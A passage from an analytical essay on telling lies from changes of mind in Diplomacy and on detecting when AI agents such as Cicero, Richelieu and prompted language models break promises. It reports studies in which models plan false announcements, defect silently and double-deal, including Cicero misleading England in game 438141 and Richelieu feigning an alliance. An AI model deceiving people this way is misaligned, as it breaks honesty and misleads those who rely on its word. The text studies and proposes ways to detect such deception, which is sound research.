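Critics also object that accounts built on expectations are circular. England trusts France because France is under an obligation, yet on these accounts the obligation comes from England's trust. *Scanlon on Promising* argues that every attempt to reduce promise-breaking to disappointed expectations runs into this kind of logical impasse. In practice, Diplomacy players who have seen a power break its word often enough stop expecting anything in particular from it, and it would be odd if that freed the power from its promises.

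A third approach makes the obligation depend on a shared practice. For John Rawls, the rule of promising includes excusing conditions, and a promise binds when the practice is just and the promisor has chosen to benefit from it. Diplomacy players might share an understanding that fair warning excuses a broken promise, or that no promise binds. Thomas Hobbes would have leaned toward the second. He thought that where no common power enforces agreements, any reasonable suspicion voids them, provided that it arises from something that happened after the agreement. Diplomacy comes close to this condition, since it has seven armed powers and no referee to enforce promises.

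Ending B therefore belongs with ending D on Hart's, Owens's and Scanlon's accounts, but on Thomson's account it belongs with ending A as long as England loses nothing.

### When the change of mind happens

To tell a lie from a change of mind, a researcher needs evidence of what the promisor intended when making the promise. One method is to ask the promisor at the time. Peskov and colleagues (2020) had Diplomacy players label their own messages as lies or truths as they sent them, and told them that a lie is a statement the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method but defined deception more broadly, to include hedging about alliances, and added a neutral label.

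They give two examples of players breaking promises they had marked as true. In the first, Germany asked whether they could keep Burgundy clear. France answered "Yes, we can do that" and then moved there. In the second, Germany said it would try for the English Channel, and England replied that it was holding London, but its army there then moved to Edinburgh. The two provinces don't touch, so the army needed a fleet to carry it, which makes a mistyped order unlikely.

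Both players appear to have meant what they wrote and changed their minds later. The printed exchanges, which are only two and four messages long, contain no retraction. If no warning followed, both cases are silent defections that began as honest promises. The labels are imperfect evidence, because a player may mislabel a message, and "we can do that" is literally true even if the sender doesn't intend to do it. In a sample of 1,611 messages, senders marked 75 as lies and experts marked 16, and they agreed on only three.

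Researchers can take a more direct approach with language models by asking for a model's plan before it makes a promise. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models write their own announcements, whereas researchers assigned them in the one-shot games described earlier. In each round, every model first states privately what it intends to do and what it will announce. The models then announce their actions publicly, one after another, so later speakers see the earlier announcements. Finally, each model sees all the announcements and chooses its action in private. Five models play ten rounds and rate how much they trust each other after each round.

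Comparing the stages gives four patterns:

| Announcement matches plan? | Action matches announcement? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fully honest |
| No | Yes | Intended deceptive |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| No | No | Premeditated deception |

France's conduct over Burgundy would be an impulsive deviation if its label was accurate. In the second row, the model planned to lie but then did what it had announced.

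Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 in six games, with about 126,000 observations. How often each model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent in the Diner's Dilemma, where a group splits the bill and each diner gains by ordering something expensive. In Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, it broke 15.3 percent. Claude-Opus-4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9 percent in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everybody loses unless someone accepts a loss for the group. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent.

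Most of the breaks were planned. In the games with the highest rates of broken promises, the private plan already contained the lie more than 90 percent of the time. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5 percent of the breaks were premeditated. Its rate of broken promises there rose from 10 percent in the first round to between 33 and 38 percent by the fifth. Plausibly, GPT-5.2 offered to volunteer, saw others offer too and then left the volunteering to them. That would be a reaction to new information, and a player in a negotiation could announce such a change. The models had no way to announce one here or in the one-shot games, and only a further message stage could show how many would.

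The share of planned breaks should be read with some caution. The first prompt asks each model separately what it will do and what it will say, which practically suggests that the two may differ, and the last prompt reminds it of its plan. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the private plan is only what the model wrote. A smaller problem is that their text excludes from the premeditated cases any action that matches neither the plan nor the announcement, but their formula would include it. For example, a model might plan to catch two fish, announce three and catch five. The rates above 90 percent come from games with only two actions, where this can't happen.

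Breaking an announcement didn't always hurt the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama models broke 98.4 percent of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 points each, compared with 2.00 when everyone orders the expensive meal. They would rank with GPT-5.2 on a count of broken promises, even though GPT-5.2's groups ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00.

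The trust ratings suggest that models trust a selfish partner more when it is open about defecting. When Shi and colleagues put Claude and GPT models together in the same game, both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one in about 90 percent of cases. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meal truthfully. Their orders and payoffs hadn't changed, but their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0 on a five-point scale. No model in these groups took back a promise, so the ratings can't show whether a retraction would have the same effect on trust.

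Being told of a retraction helps a partner only if it acts on the information. A single Llama model playing with four GPT models seemed to treat their announcements as true. It ordered the cheap meal when they announced that they would, and earned 0.82 points to their 2.37. Its score fell to 0.23 when it spoke last, after receiving all four announcements. An honest retraction would presumably help a model like this most, because it responds to what others announce.

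When models can talk freely, planned deception may take the form of silence. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could write what they liked or nothing at all. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Among agents with competing goals, premeditated rounds outnumbered impulsive ones by about four to one, while among agents with shared goals the ratio was roughly reversed. In 61 to 93 percent of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive message, because they had planned to withhold something. In *The Structure of Deception*, Shi (2026) concludes from both experiments that the form of deception depends on the interaction, with required announcements producing planned false commitments and free conversation allowing planned silence.

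Diplomacy doesn't require players to discuss their plans, so a model that has decided to break a promise may stop mentioning it. A detector that checks each message for lies will find none. The final orders still reveal the defection if the analyst has kept a record of the promise.

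## Messages to other powers that contradict a promise

In minute 6 of the constructed example, France tells Germany that the Brest fleet is going to the Channel. England can't see this message, so France's promises to England stay in force in the ledger, and ending D would be a silent defection whether or not France had sent the message. The message helps us date France's change of plan and judge whether France ever meant what it told England.

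A message to a third power contradicts a promise when no single set of orders can satisfy both. Diplomacy players have many opportunities to send such messages. As Meta writes in its introduction to the game, they can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal".

### Lining up the conversations

To find contradicting messages, an analyst needs the finished ledger and the unfiltered message log. The procedure has four steps:

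1. For each promise, look up when it began and ended. A promise that still stood at the deadline ended there.
2. Collect everything the promisor wrote to other powers during the phase about the same unit, the same province or the same target of attack.
3. Check whether one legal set of orders could satisfy both the promise and the other statement.
4. If not, record a contradiction, and note whether the statement came before the promise, while it stood or after it ended.

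The search covers the whole phase because a statement from before the promise can be the most revealing one.

For the third step, let $S(p)$ be the complete sets of legal orders with which the promisor would keep promise $p$, and $S(q)$ the sets that fit its statement $q$ to another power. The two contradict each other when

$$S(p)\neq\varnothing,\qquad S(q)\neq\varnothing,\qquad S(p)\cap S(q)=\varnothing$$

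The first two conditions exclude statements that no orders could satisfy, such as an offer to use an army to support a fleet into the Channel. Without these conditions, an impossible promise would contradict everything its maker wrote.

The ledger's own test covers the orders for one unit, but this test needs complete sets of orders because a power's statements may involve several units. Suppose France tells Germany that either the Brest fleet or the Paris army will go to Picardy, tells England that Brest is going to the Mid-Atlantic, and tells Italy that Paris is going to Burgundy. Any two of these statements are compatible, but France can't satisfy all three. Checking pairs would miss this, so it is safer to also test each promise against all the promisor's other current statements together.

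If two contradictory promises both stand at the deadline, the analyst knows before looking at the orders that the promisor must break at least one of them.

### Which orders are incompatible

The simplest contradiction is two different orders for one unit in the same turn, such as sending the Brest fleet to both the Mid-Atlantic and the Channel. But France can truthfully tell England that the fleet will move to the Mid-Atlantic in the spring and tell Germany that it will enter the Channel in the fall.

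A power also contradicts itself if it announces a move into a province that it has promised to stay out of. A move by any of its units counts, not only by the unit discussed in the original conversation. The exact promise matters, because staying out of a province is different from keeping it empty. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, includes an illustration in which England asks France, "Bounce in the English Channel?" A bounce is a standoff, which two powers can arrange by both moving to the same space. If France has promised England to keep the Channel empty in this way, it keeps the promise by moving there.

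The third common contradiction is offering to support an attack on a power after promising it peace. Suppose that in the fall after ending D, France promises England peace and tells Germany that the French fleet in the Channel will support a German move into the North Sea, where England has a fleet. France cannot keep both promises. If the players haven't defined "peace", the analyst can use the definition in the peace contract of Kramár and colleagues, which also forbids helping a third power's unit to attack.

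If France only urges Germany to attack England, the message does not count as a contradiction, because France has committed none of its own units. The test detects only incompatible orders, so it misses other kinds of disloyalty. Bakhtin and colleagues print messages to France and Germany that Cicero, playing England, generated from the same plan to convoy an army to Belgium. It asks France to support the convoy, then asks Germany for the same support and predicts that France will fall. Both messages fit the same orders, although France would probably not have helped if it had read the second one.

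In another plan, England tells Germany that it is moving to the Barents Sea, an aggressive move against Russia. It asks Russia whether an English army in Norway would be a problem, but doesn't mention the Barents Sea. The two messages don't contradict each other, so a researcher who wants to count omissions or disloyal talk needs separate categories for them.

### What the timing suggests

| When the promisor writes to the third power | What this suggests | Another explanation |
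|---|---|---|
| Before it makes the promise | Double-dealing from the start | It has since changed its mind in the promisee's favor and has not told the third power |
| While the promise stands, with no retraction later | It has decided to defect, or is keeping both options open | It is lying to the third power |
| While the promise stands, shortly before a retraction | A delay in telling the promisee | It is using the delay to prepare an attack |
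| After the promise has ended | Nothing, since there is no promise left to contradict | None needed |
| In the same round as the promise | At least one statement was false when written | A language model lost track of its own plan |

In continuous chat, the order of a promise and a contradicting message is usually certain because the same player wrote both. It is less clear when the promise depends on the other side's acceptance. Suppose France offers England a deal in minute 1, tells Germany the opposite in minute 2, and England accepts in minute 3. The ledger dates the promise from minute 3, so France appears to have planned a betrayal before promising anything. But France last wrote to England in minute 1 and may have been comparing offers. Leaving an old offer open is careless, but less serious than making a promise one already plans to break. When comparing a promise with messages to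 other powers, the analyst should therefore date it from the promisor's last message about it.

When messages are sent in simultaneous rounds, their order within a round is unknown, but a contradiction can still be stronger evidence that the model did not simply change its mind. For example, a model might promise England that it will move to the Mid-Atlantic and tell Germany in the same round that it will move to the Channel. It received no news from either power between the two messages, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the contradiction.

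Timestamps in some records of human games are too coarse to establish the order of messages. In *England's Chat Archive*, a player's record of one game, several messages are all stamped Monday, 2 PM. A player could make a promise, contradict it and withdraw it within that hour. If the archive keeps the messages in sequence, the analyst can recover their order, but not how much time passed between them.

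### France's message to Germany in the four endings

France's announcement in minute 6 contradicts both of its promises to England, and the contradiction is the same in every ending. What differs is how long England goes without hearing about the Channel:

| Ending | When England hears of the plan | Gap after the message to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minute 7, as a request | 1 minute |
| B | Minute 8 | 2 minutes |
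| C | Five seconds before the deadline | 3 minutes 55 seconds |
| D | Never | Never closes |

A two-minute gap is weak evidence of bad faith. The human players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' games sent about one message every 75 seconds, so France may simply have written to Germany first and England next. It may also have wanted Germany's answer before giving up a working deal with England.

The gap would look worse if France had written to England in minute 7 about something else, because France would have passed up a chance to mention the Channel. If France had used that message to repeat its promise, a delay would no longer be a plausible explanation. The analyst should therefore record the gap's length and what the promisor told the promisee during it.

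The logs of endings B and D can be identical until minute 8, so until then a program watching the game live couldn't tell an honest player who is slow to write from one who will never write.

In ending B, France may also tell Italy in minute 9 that its fleet in Brest is going to the Channel. This message contradicts no current promise, because France has already withdrawn its promises to England. A program that compared the message with every promise in the log, including those that have ended, would wrongly report a contradiction.

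### Finding out which statement was the lie

In ending D, France tells England one thing and Germany another, then does what it told Germany. The orders show only what France wanted at the deadline, so they don't establish that it was lying to England or being honest with Germany when it sent the messages.

Suppose that in minute 6 France still intends to move to the Mid-Atlantic, but tells Germany it is moving to the Channel because Germany has offered to stay out of Burgundy if France turns against England. In minute 9, France realizes that England is leaving the Channel open and decides to take it. France's promise to England was sincere for the eight minutes before that decision. Its message to Germany was a lie when France wrote it, even though France later chose the same move for a different reason.

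Bakhtin and colleagues faced the same problem when they prepared human games for training Cicero. They wanted to label each message with the orders it was about. The sender's orders at the end of the turn were not always reliable labels, because the sender might have lied or changed plans after later messages.

If France goes to the Mid-Atlantic, it has kept its promise to England, and what it told Germany is false. France may have lied to Germany from the beginning, or it may have been planning in minute 6 to betray England and later changed its mind. France can also use a false plan to test whether Germany passes on what it hears. If France tells only Germany about the Channel and England soon asks about it, France knows that Germany does.

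The sender's own labels, which Peskov and colleagues collected for *It Takes Two to Lie*, can help to separate these cases. The University of Maryland's *diplomacy data* page gives the format of the resulting files, which cover twelve games. Besides the sender's label, each message has a number for its position among all the messages of the game, across every conversation. A researcher can use these two fields to put a player's statements to different powers in order and see which ones the player considered false:

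| France's label on the promise to England | France's label on the message to Germany | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | France misled Germany |
| False | True | France misled England |
| True | True | France changed its mind between the two messages |
| False | False | France planned something else, such as holding in Brest |

The position numbers give the order of the messages but not the time between them, so this method can't measure how long a contradiction lasted.

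For language models, the summary that Duffy and colleagues collect before the orders could serve a similar purpose, because it covers all of a model's conversations in the phase. A model that has told one power its fleet in Brest will move to the Mid-Atlantic, and another that it will move to the Channel, should list both moves and indicate which one it means. But the model writes the summary after the negotiation has ended, so it gives the model's intention at that point, not when it made either promise.

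### Cicero as France in game 438141

The best-known real case comes from Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive. They examined transcripts of Cicero's games against people. In game 438141, Cicero played France. A summary of the survey by two of its authors, Park and O'Gara (2023), gives the messages in this order:

1. France proposes to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England holds. Germany agrees to do it.
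2. France offers England an alliance and promises to "support the North Sea". England accepts.
3. France writes to Germany: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

The third message contradicts France's promise to support England in the North Sea, because it implies that France won't give the support. The first exchange does not contradict the promise on its own. Germany agreed to invade, but France could still have supported England while Germany attacked.

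Park and colleagues argue that France cannot just have changed its mind, because it approached England only after planning the attack with Germany. The order of the messages supports their argument but doesn't prove it. France could have dropped the German plan, made England a sincere promise and then gone back to Germany, especially as Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. The last message is better evidence because France presents England's false belief as a reason for Germany to move, which fits a trap better than a plan revived at the last moment.

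France may instead have been luring Germany into an attack that France intended to block by supporting England, though this is less likely. Park and colleagues rely on selected messages and do not report France's orders for the turn, which would show whether it supported England. From the messages alone, it is fairly safe to say that France misled one of the two powers, and much more likely England than Germany. In a statement to AFP carried by SpaceDaily, Meta did not contest the claim that Cicero had deceived players.

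Park and colleagues give a second example from the same game. France agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England instead. This time the contradicting message came after the promise, and Park and colleagues call it a betrayal rather than premeditated deception. The distinction is reasonable because the order is consistent with a change of mind.

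It is less clear whether France broke its promise, and if so how. An attack through the demilitarized zone would violate the agreement, but an attack by another route might not. France's message was also only a proposal, which Germany could refuse. And France may have told England before the deadline that the zone no longer applied. Depending on these details, the ledger could record a silent defection, an explicit retraction or a kept promise.

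### Richelieu as Germany

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a turn in which the Diplomacy agent of the same name, built from a language model, played Germany and was fighting England in Holland and Belgium. England proposed a ceasefire and an alliance against France. Under the proposal, German units would support an English attack on Brest, and English fleets would later help Germany take Spain and Portugal.

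Richelieu suspected a trick, since England could attack Belgium or Berlin if German units left to help at Brest. Richelieu pretended to accept the alliance while telling France that it was willing to stop fighting, so that France could concentrate on defending itself against England. England then attacked Belgium from Holland, but the attack failed because Richelieu had kept its units in Belgium.

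Germany's two statements are incompatible, because it could not support an attack on Brest and also stop fighting France. Guan and colleagues don't say which message it sent first, but they report that the agent was pretending when it accepted, which is more direct evidence of its intention than the order of the messages would be. Richelieu's background instructions permit it to deceive other players, and it considers whether deception is necessary before each message.

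Comparing messages with orders could miss this case. If Germany's promise depended on England keeping the ceasefire, the promise lapsed when England attacked, and the ledger would not show that Germany broke it. The message to France reveals that Germany was negotiating with both sides.

When another player lies to Richelieu, the agent can't check the statement against that player's private messages to other powers. It estimates whether the statement is true by comparing it with the goals it has inferred for the speaker, and it also uses what the speaker has told it, similar past situations and an honesty score for that player. In a test where Richelieu agents played all seven powers, they inferred other powers' goals correctly about three-quarters of the time. An analyst with the full log can check many statements that the players had to guess about.

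### Relayed, public and vague statements

Players often report what others have told them. In a conversation in Hugging Face's *diplomacy detection*, a collection of messages from human games, Italy asks Germany, "Did France tell you he was moving to Burgundy, or was that a stab?" Germany answers that France hadn't informed it, and that England has led it to believe the move is part of a play for Belgium. This is Germany's account of England's words. England may have written something else, and Germany may have a reason to misreport it. (Italy's question also suggests that, to this player at least, a move announced in advance was not a stab.)

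An analyst should find England's original message and check whether it contradicts the promise. If the log doesn't contain that message, the analyst can record the relayed version as hearsay but shouldn't count it as a contradiction by England. Forwarded messages need the same check, because a player can alter or invent the text.

Public statements are easier to handle. If France announces to the whole board that Brest is going to the Channel, England also receives the announcement, so France has withdrawn its promise openly rather than contradicted it in secret. A message to a group works the same way for its members. In *England's Chat Archive*, Russia tells Italy, France and England that it is now moving from Holland to Helgoland Bight "instead". This notifies any of the three that expected a different move, but not Turkey or the other powers.

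Vague statements cannot be tested. "I'm with you against England" fits almost any orders France could give. The categories used by Li and colleagues offer a rough filter because they separate plans, thoughts and goals about a move from compliments and reassurance, and only the first kind is likely to contain something testable. Researchers should report how many statements they set aside as too vague, because they will find no contradictions for a player who never names an order.

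A published log may also lack whole conversations. In the supplement to the Cicero paper, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that they asked human players after the games for consent to publish their exchanges with the agent. If Germany's player refuses, France's promise to England may look consistent because the log omits the message to Germany that contradicts it. Finding no contradiction in an incomplete log is therefore weak evidence that France was consistent, though any contradiction that does appear still counts.

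### Recent studies of what agents tell different partners

Private messages to several powers are central to Diplomacy, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to systematically compare what one agent tells different powers about the same order. Recent work instead compares an agent's statements with its actions or plans.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what language-model agents say they will do in a sustainability game with what they do on the next turn. The agents' declarations were dishonest 44 percent of the time when the rules gave no permission to lie, and 65 percent when they did. Most of the increase came from "diversion", in which an agent names one target and attacks another. Diversions rose from 17 to 34 percent. In Diplomacy, an agent might name a false target to one neighbor while telling an ally the real one, and only comparing the two conversations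 would reveal that it was coordinating the attack.

Yao and colleagues have Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate Diplomacy messages on six measures, one of which is how well they match the agent's stated negotiation strategy. This measure can't test for double-dealing, because if an agent's strategy is to promise England peace while planning an attack with Germany, messages that do so match it perfectly.

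## How a playing agent's plan changes after it has promised

A program can break a promise that matched its plan when it was made, because the plan may change before the deadline. Two kinds of Diplomacy agent leave evidence of such changes. Cicero, Meta's agent from 2022, computes a plan before it writes a message. The language models in Duffy and colleagues' harness have no separate planner, but they write out their plans.

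### From plan to message in Cicero

Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes a cycle of four steps:

1. From the board and its conversations, Cicero predicts what every power will do.
2. It refines these predictions by planning and forms an *intent*, a set of orders for itself and for the power it is writing to.
3. A language model writes several candidate messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters remove candidates that make no sense, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

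Cicero's own orders in the intent are the ones it currently plans to give. If it plays France in the constructed example and plans to move its fleet from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic, the language model may well include that move in a message to England, and England will take it as a promise.

Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the orders that sender and recipient will most likely give if nobody writes again. This is closer to a forecast than a promise, since any new message can change it. Cicero recomputes its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the deadline it plays the latest one. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 per negotiation phase in an eight-year game, so it may have recomputed its intent many times between a promise made in the first minute and the deadline.

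Negotiation is meant to produce some of these changes. In one illustration, Cicero plays France and has offered to stop fighting England if England does the same. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet to the North Atlantic. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero attacks Edinburgh instead. The attack breaks no promise, because England turned the offer down.

### What holds Cicero to an earlier promise

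Cicero keeps no list of its promises. An earlier promise can affect the new plan only as part of the conversation that the planner takes into account. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero chooses the orders $a_i$ that maximize

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\log\tau_i(a_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the final score Cicero can expect if it gives these orders and the other powers act as predicted ($\pi_{-i}$), and $\tau_i$ is the estimated probability that a human player would give the same orders after the same conversation. The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.003.

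Suppose Cicero has promised England the Mid-Atlantic, and a human who had written the same messages would be 100 times as likely to go there as to enter the Channel. The second term then favors the Mid-Atlantic by $0.003 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.014. The seven scores in a game add up to 1, so an average player gets 0.143. Cicero will break the promise if the Channel raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. Even if a human were 10,000 times as likely to keep the promise, the threshold would rise only to 2.8 points. (In the first turn of a game, Brown and colleagues strengthen the pull toward human play tenfold to get more human-like openings, so a promise may count for more in Spring 1901.)

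Cicero may also never consider a betrayal that the conversation makes very unlikely. For each power, it evaluates only the 35 sets of orders that a human would most likely give after the same conversation.

Neither effect obliges the agent to keep its promise. The estimate $\tau_i$ comes from a model that imitates human players, who keep some promises and break others. The model's input is also limited in length, so promises from early in the game can drop out of it.

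The expected score $u_i$ gives no weight to promises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behavior, includes natural-language negotiation among the skills that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error for a reward, can master. In Cicero, reinforcement learning trained the part that evaluates positions, using games without any messages, while the language model learned to write promises by imitating people. Cicero can therefore estimate the value of the Channel but not the harm a reputation for lying would do. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer of the Cicero team, who gave this weakness as a reason for abandoning deception. The weakness matters just as much when Cicero decides whether to keep a promise it made sincerely.

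Promises about later turns have even less planning behind them. Cicero plans only the current turn and fills in the rest of the intent with a prediction of what a human would do next. If it promises in the spring to stay out of the Channel in the fall, it has no worked-out plan for the fall to support the promise.

### Nothing makes Cicero announce a change

England can learn of a new plan from Cicero only if Cicero writes to it again. A separate model, the message scheduler, determines whether Cicero writes. Its input includes the board and the conversations but not the intent, so a change of plan does not in itself prompt a message. Because this could leave Cicero silent when its plan required communication, Brown and colleagues added two rules. In the first two years of a game, Cicero tries to write to every power at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to any power that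 its initial intent involves in a support, a convoy or a joint attack. Neither rule prompts a message when the intent changes later in the phase.

The scheduler also often timed messages for just before the deadline or even after it. Its training data did not record when turns began or ended. Brown and colleagues therefore ignored its timing and sent each message after 15 seconds, or as soon as Cicero had finished planning and writing if that took longer. If Cicero happens to retract a promise, nothing ensures that the other player gets enough notice.

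If Cicero's plan has moved to the Channel and the scheduler decides to write to England, two filters affect what England can learn. The first removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, such as the false reassurance "still going to the Mid-Atlantic". In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan. The second filter compares eight candidate messages by how the recipient would probably react, and discards the three worst for Cicero when the differences are large enough. An honest warning that leads England to cover the Channel would probably be among them.

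Shortcuts taken for speed also meant that Cicero could send a promise that was already out of date. Its games against people had five-minute turns, and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate. Brown and colleagues gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. The machine that wrote to England started afresh only when England sent a message. If Germany made an attractive offer in the meantime, England could still receive a promise based on the plan from before the offer. The machines also reused an intent for several outgoing messages when no new messages had come in.

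### The dispute over changes of mind

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, wrote that it is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages match what it is planning at the time. He added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind ..." (*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the statement, including the trailing dots.) The team's account, MetaAI_Official, likewise wrote when answering questions on Reddit that Cicero may change its mind and not follow through, but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

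Park and colleagues reject this defense. They hold that an honest commitment requires the promisor to mean it at the time and then uphold it. They argue that Cicero failed on both counts, and they use game 438141 as their example of a promise it never meant to keep. In one of their examples of a broken deal, Cicero, playing Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with the human playing Russia and later attacked. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take the safe gains in Turkey and then stab Austria.

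Russia's question suggests that it had received no warning, which would make the attack a silent defection. Cicero's explanation is poor evidence of why it attacked, because the language model that wrote the explanation did not choose the orders, and Brown and colleagues list explaining the reasons for a complex set of orders among the model's common weaknesses. The explanation could still be true. Cicero predicts every power's orders, so a log of its predictions would show how likely a Russian attack seemed at the time.

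The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Lewis compares a message with Cicero's plan at that moment, while Park and colleagues, in the second part of their standard, compare it with what Cicero does later. Cicero can easily pass the first test and fail the second, because it often changes its plan and nothing pushes it to say so.

Lewis's claim is also only approximately true. Experts judged 93 percent of Cicero's unfiltered messages in 126 selected positions consistent with its plan, but that test could not detect the outdated intents that occurred in live games. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes a researcher's much harsher assessment that Cicero's talk is "not reflective of what it's actually doing", although the same study found Cicero less deceptive than human players. The two assessments may differ partly because Cicero can change its plan after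 sending a message.

Park and colleagues count training on a "truthful" subset of human games among Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest. Brown and colleagues removed only 5 percent of turns, and only from the training data of a model that labelled old messages with plans and did not play. They chose the turns after which a player was most likely to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". People probably complain less when they have been warned of a change of plan, so the filter may have removed more silent defections than open retractions.

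Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, wrote that Cicero gets clearly better results when it is honest and works with its allies over the long term. This fits how it chooses orders. If betrayal seldom improves its results, Cicero will keep most of its promises, but it will do so because the promised orders still look best.

### What a dated record can settle

A log of Cicero's plans, with the time of each, would settle much of the dispute. Wongkamjan and colleagues took planned moves from Cicero's internal record for their own games, so researchers can obtain at least some of this information. Suppose Cicero plays France in ending D of the constructed example, and consider two possible logs:

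| Time | Event | Plan for Brest, first log | Plan for Brest, second log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | France promises England the Mid-Atlantic | Mid-Atlantic | Channel |
| Minute 5 | Germany offers to stay out of Burgundy | Changes to Channel | Channel |
| Minute 6 | France tells Germany about the Channel | Channel | Channel |
| Deadline | Brest moves to the Channel | Channel | Channel |

The messages and orders are identical in both logs. In the first, France's promise matched its plan when France sent it, and the plan changed after Germany's offer, as Lewis's account would predict. In the second, the promise was already false when France sent it. A record of the intent given to the language model would show whether its message departed from the current plan or followed an outdated one.

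Neither log can show whether France should have told England about the change. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a critical essay, concedes that Cicero's plan could technically have changed between any two messages, even in game 438141, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. As an example of a real change of mind, it describes two people who agree to rent a flat together before one of them gets a dream job in another town. Telling the other person at once, so that they can make new plans, is very different from saying nothing for weeks. Cicero has no mechanism for telling its partner at once when its plan changes.

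The argument assumes that a player should tell the promisee when a promise no longer holds. Many people would expect this of an agent whose developers describe it as honest, even though the rules of Diplomacy don't require it and one could call Cicero's silence ordinary play. Developers who describe an agent as honest are claiming more than that it follows the rules. A program could compare each new plan with the agent's standing promises and write to the promisee whenever they conflict. Cicero would probably score lower if it did this, since its filter tends to discard messages that reveal a hostile plan.

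### Summaries and diaries in prompted models

In Duffy and colleagues' harness, each model writes a summary that lists which agreements it will keep, then relies on that summary when choosing its orders. The summary is the nearest equivalent to a planner's output that an analyst could log, since a prompted language model has no planner.

The summary divides the phase into two periods in which the plan can change. Suppose France's last message to England promises the Mid-Atlantic, and Brest then moves to the Channel:

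| France's summary | When the plan changed |
|---|---|
| Lists the agreement and says France will keep it | Probably after the summary |
| Lists the agreement but says France will go to the Channel | Before the summary, and possibly before the promise |
| Leaves the agreement out | Unclear; France may have lost track of it |

In the first case, France received no messages between the summary and the orders, so it can't have been reacting to news from another power. It may have judged the board differently, misread its own summary, or produced a different answer on a second attempt.

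In the second case, other records may narrow the time of the change. Each model rates the other powers on a scale from Enemy to Ally, and the harness updates the ratings after a negotiation round. If France's rating of England drops to Enemy after round 1 and France repeats its promise in round 2, the repeated promise was probably insincere. But the ratings don't specify orders, and a model may attack a power it rates as friendly. The written strategies that Yao and colleagues collect in every round are more useful if they name orders. The models in Duffy and colleagues' harness also have a private strategic diary, which could help date changes over several turns if the harness saves each version.

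The third case can look exactly like ending D. Suppose France agrees to go to the Mid-Atlantic and then summarizes the talks as "Germany wants pressure on England. The Channel is open." Because the summary leaves out the promise, France may send its fleet in Brest to the Channel without ever having decided to break its word. The messages and orders would be the same as in a deliberate betrayal. Conversely, if France openly retracts the promise in round 3 but its summary still contains the old agreement, it may go to the Mid-Atlantic after all, and England will have covered the Channel unnecessarily.

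A single summary that omits a promise can't show whether the model forgot it or left it out deliberately, but many summaries together might. If a model omits promises that conflict with its plans much more often than promises that fit them, poor memory is an unlikely explanation.

Friendly relations may restrain some prompted models. o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2 in games without negotiation, but only 0.65 points more in games with negotiation, where the difference was not statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to take their territory. They did not test whether specific promises had this effect, and o3 may just gain less from negotiation.

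Even a clearly written intention doesn't prove why a model broke a promise. Suppose France's summary includes the sentence, "I will take the Channel because Germany's offer is better." The model reads the summary, the board and its instructions before choosing its orders, so any of them can influence the choice. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model gave an elaborate explanation for naming a suspect in a crime, although measurements showed that it had chosen by race.

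Instructions can have a large effect on what a model orders. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to encourage attacks, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent. One version told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' moves second. A model given that instruction might drop a support it had promised, while its summary blamed something the ally had said. (Their main benchmark used simpler prompts.)

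Duffy and colleagues' harness includes a tool for replaying a single phase, which they ran 30 to 120 times per experiment to study prompts and persuasion. An analyst could also use it to test the reason France gave. If the fleet in Brest moves to the Channel just as often after the analyst deletes Germany's offer from the summary, the offer probably had little to do with the move. Where the summary omits the promise to England, the analyst could add it and count how often France then moves to the Mid-Atlantic. The same method would show how many apparent betrayals disappear when the model is reminded of its promise.

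## How reliably language models can follow a changing promise

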